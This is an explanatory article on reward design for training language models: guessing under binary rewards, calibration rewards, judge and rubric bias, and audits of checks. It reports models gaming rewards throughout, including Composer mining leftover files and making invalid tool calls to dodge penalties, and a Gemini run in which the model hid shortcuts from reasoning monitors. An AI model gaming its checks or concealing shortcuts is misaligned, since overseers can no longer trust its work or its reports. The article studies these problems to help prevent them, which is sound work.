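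If only the final answer counts, a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are more common when there are few possible answers. A model guessing at random is unlikely to find the right whole number between 0 and 999, but it will pick the better of two essays half the time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* studies this problem in models that judge other models' answers. The judge reads two answers to a question, writes a critique and picks the better one, and ordinary training rewards only the pick. In one example, a judge picked the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but only because it was better structured. The judge called both answers factually correct, although a human critic had found historical errors in the rejected one.

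The researchers compared the judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time. The rate was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with 7 billion weights. These figures may be somewhat too high, since human critics also miss faults. In mathematics, the models rarely reached right answers through invalid reasoning.

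To discourage guessing, the researchers added a bonus to the reward. A wrong pick earns 0 and a right pick earns 1, plus the bonus if the critique's main points match those of the human critique. Averaged over seven tests of judging, a judge with 7 billion weights scored 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The critiques changed more than the scores. The judge trained without the bonus relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the judge trained with it more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable".

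The better critiques also helped in later training. The researchers trained a separate model with each judge, then compared the two models' answers. The model trained with the bonus judge won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%.

The bonus can also be exploited. When it depended only on how many of the human critic's points appeared in the judge's critique, the judge tended to game it, presumably by listing as many faults as possible. The final version also counts how many of the judge's points the human critic had made. Giving the bonus for wrong picks as well lowered the average to 62.8%, so the right-or-wrong check still helped to stop the judge from gaming the bonus.

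### Guessing instead of admitting doubt

A binary reward can teach a model to guess rather than admit it doesn't know. If a model is 20% confident in an answer, guessing gets an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, while "I don't know" always gets 0. With this reward, GRPO gives "I don't know" the same advantage as a wrong answer. If one of eight attempts is correct, six are wrong and one is "I don't know", the six wrong answers and the "I don't know" each get an advantage of −0.125.

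*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that declining to answer is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, however unsure the model is. The paper also reviews the tests used on popular leaderboards and finds that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model state its confidence along with its answer. The reward is

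R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. The table shows the average reward when the model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right.

| Response | Binary reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, stated confidence 100% | 0.2 | −0.60 |
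| Best guess, stated confidence 20% | 0.2 | +0.04 |
| Best guess, stated confidence 0% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, stated confidence 0% | 0 | 0 |

In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of p. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. That incentive depends on the first term of the formula. With only the squared penalty, the deliberately wrong answer would get a perfect score of 0, while the honest guess would average −0.16.

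The choice of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, penalises uncertainty more heavily. Under it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the documents needed to answer them. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

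| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The binary reward made the model's confidence less reliable on the other tests. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Asking the model trained with the binary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. In mathematics, the calibration reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

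An error of 0.21 on new kinds of question is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. It still answers every question, so a developer has to set the confidence level below which the system declines to answer. But the improvement didn't require critiques, because the calibration reward uses the same right-or-wrong check as before. Overconfident guessing is therefore more the fault of the usual reward formula than of the check.

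### Passing the test without doing the task

To make training problems for Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working programs and had the model write them again. An attempt succeeded if it passed the feature's original tests. In some attempts, the model found leftover files and used them to work out details of the missing code. These programs worked and passed the tests, but rewarding them would teach the model to search for traces of the solution instead of writing the code. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes such rewards as underspecified, because they check only the result, while the developer also wants a sound process.

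Cursor found other shortcuts when it trained Composer on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training software originally discarded attempts containing an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid a bad reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures.

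Composer also began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. This habit was harder to notice because asking is right when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never favoured editing over asking more questions. The developers noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward.

Models often find shortcuts like these by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models stumbled on some exploits, earned a reward and then used them more and more. But a loophole doesn't always lead to cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit flawed coding tests unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

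Researchers disagree about how far the lesson spreads. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a later Anthropic experiment that found a narrower effect. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, and it cheated on graded tasks. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, unless it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. It seems to have learned to do whatever earns a good grade.

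Some models now rarely cheat. In 25 scenarios designed by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent may have hundreds of chances to cheat, so even a rate of 0.8% can lead to several instances of cheating.

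### Pleasing the judge

When an AI judge scores open-ended answers, a model can raise its score by appealing to the judge's preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

A judge's biases include a preference for long answers, flattery and statements that the answer is correct. A model can keep increasing the part of its score that comes from these biases. The risk also exists when a model grades its own answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) warns that such a model may learn to satisfy its own grading habits, raising its scores without improving its answers.

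A rubric makes the judge's task more specific, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that models exploit rubrics too. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

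Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed an answer had stated something it left out, or accepted a loosely related point.

A better grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Judges using the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader, but judges without the rubric still preferred those of the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. It improved mostly on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and these criteria probably encouraged it to write longer answers with more claims.

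The researchers also found a warning sign that can be measured without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. Training narrowed this gap at first. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, at about the point where the stronger judges' scores stopped rising. The weak grader's scores kept rising after that.

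Written critiques can pass on biases in a similar way. Suppose a critic is biased toward commented code and requests a comment whenever it reviews the `range` function. With that critique in its prompt, the self-teacher gives comments a higher probability, so the student learns to add them to every function. The program passes its tests with or without comments, so adding a binary reward would do little to correct the habit. The student can also learn the critic's factual errors this way, though tests can sometimes catch those.

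### When feedback changes only what the model writes

Developers can read a model's written reasoning to catch shortcuts. If training penalises the model for writing about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by still taking it without saying so.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of directly rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

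Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common over the same period. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the change.

If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Training would then have reduced how much the model wrote about shortcuts far more than it reduced how often the model took them openly.

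The run is only indirect evidence about critiques, because a critique can also recommend a better action, such as "Fix the function and leave the tests alone", which might teach the model to avoid the shortcut. But with that critique in its prompt, the self-teacher would probably also give a low probability to reasoning such as "I could change the test instead." If the loss covers the reasoning, the student learns not to write that sentence, whether or not it stops changing tests. Detailed feedback could therefore be more precise than a penalty at removing the evidence a monitor needs. Self-distillation can make models express less doubt, so it can change this kind of text.

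Developers can reduce this risk by applying critiques only to actions and final answers and leaving the reasoning out of the loss. The critiques may still affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning or using those systems' output as a training signal.

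### A narrow check or a broad critic

A binary check covers little, but developers can measure how often it is wrong. They can read a test suite, run it on programs they know are faulty, and add a test whenever a faulty program passes. This is harder, but still possible, when the check is an AI judge that compares an answer with the known correct one.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether such an audit can predict cheating. They looked at 14 kinds of empty answer that AI judges sometimes accept as correct. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. Models exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the first exploit had the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first exploit in only six of those runs.

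All 12 cases involved hard problems, where an accepted empty answer may be the only success in its group. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of +0.875, while each of six successes gets +0.25. The researchers had first trained the models to produce some empty answers. Without that step, no model exploited the judge within 300 training steps. The experiment therefore shows which loophole a model is likely to find first, but not how often models exploit the judge in ordinary training.

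Critiques are harder to audit because someone has to decide whether each one is true and whether it addresses the main fault. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, three AI models checked 49 critiques that people had labelled as sound or flawed.

| Model checking the critiques | Right without a human critique | Right when comparing with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
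| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

The sample is small, but the two smaller models did no better than chance without a human critique. A developer who uses an AI critic to avoid the expense of human critiques may therefore still need some to check it. That expense may be worthwhile for essays or medical advice, where no simple test covers what matters. When a program already has good tests, a critic adds less coverage and introduces a new source of error.

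Developers can also use a critic to find faults in the binary check. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. The critic, an AI judge, was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Developers can use the judge's findings to repair the test, so that the shortcut no longer earns a reward and training gives the model no incentive to hide it. If they instead penalise the model for what the judge finds, it may learn to cheat in ways the judge doesn't recognise. Cursor used automated monitoring to find and diagnose Composer's workarounds, but this works only for shortcuts the monitor can detect, and *EvilGenie*'s good results were for unambiguous cases.
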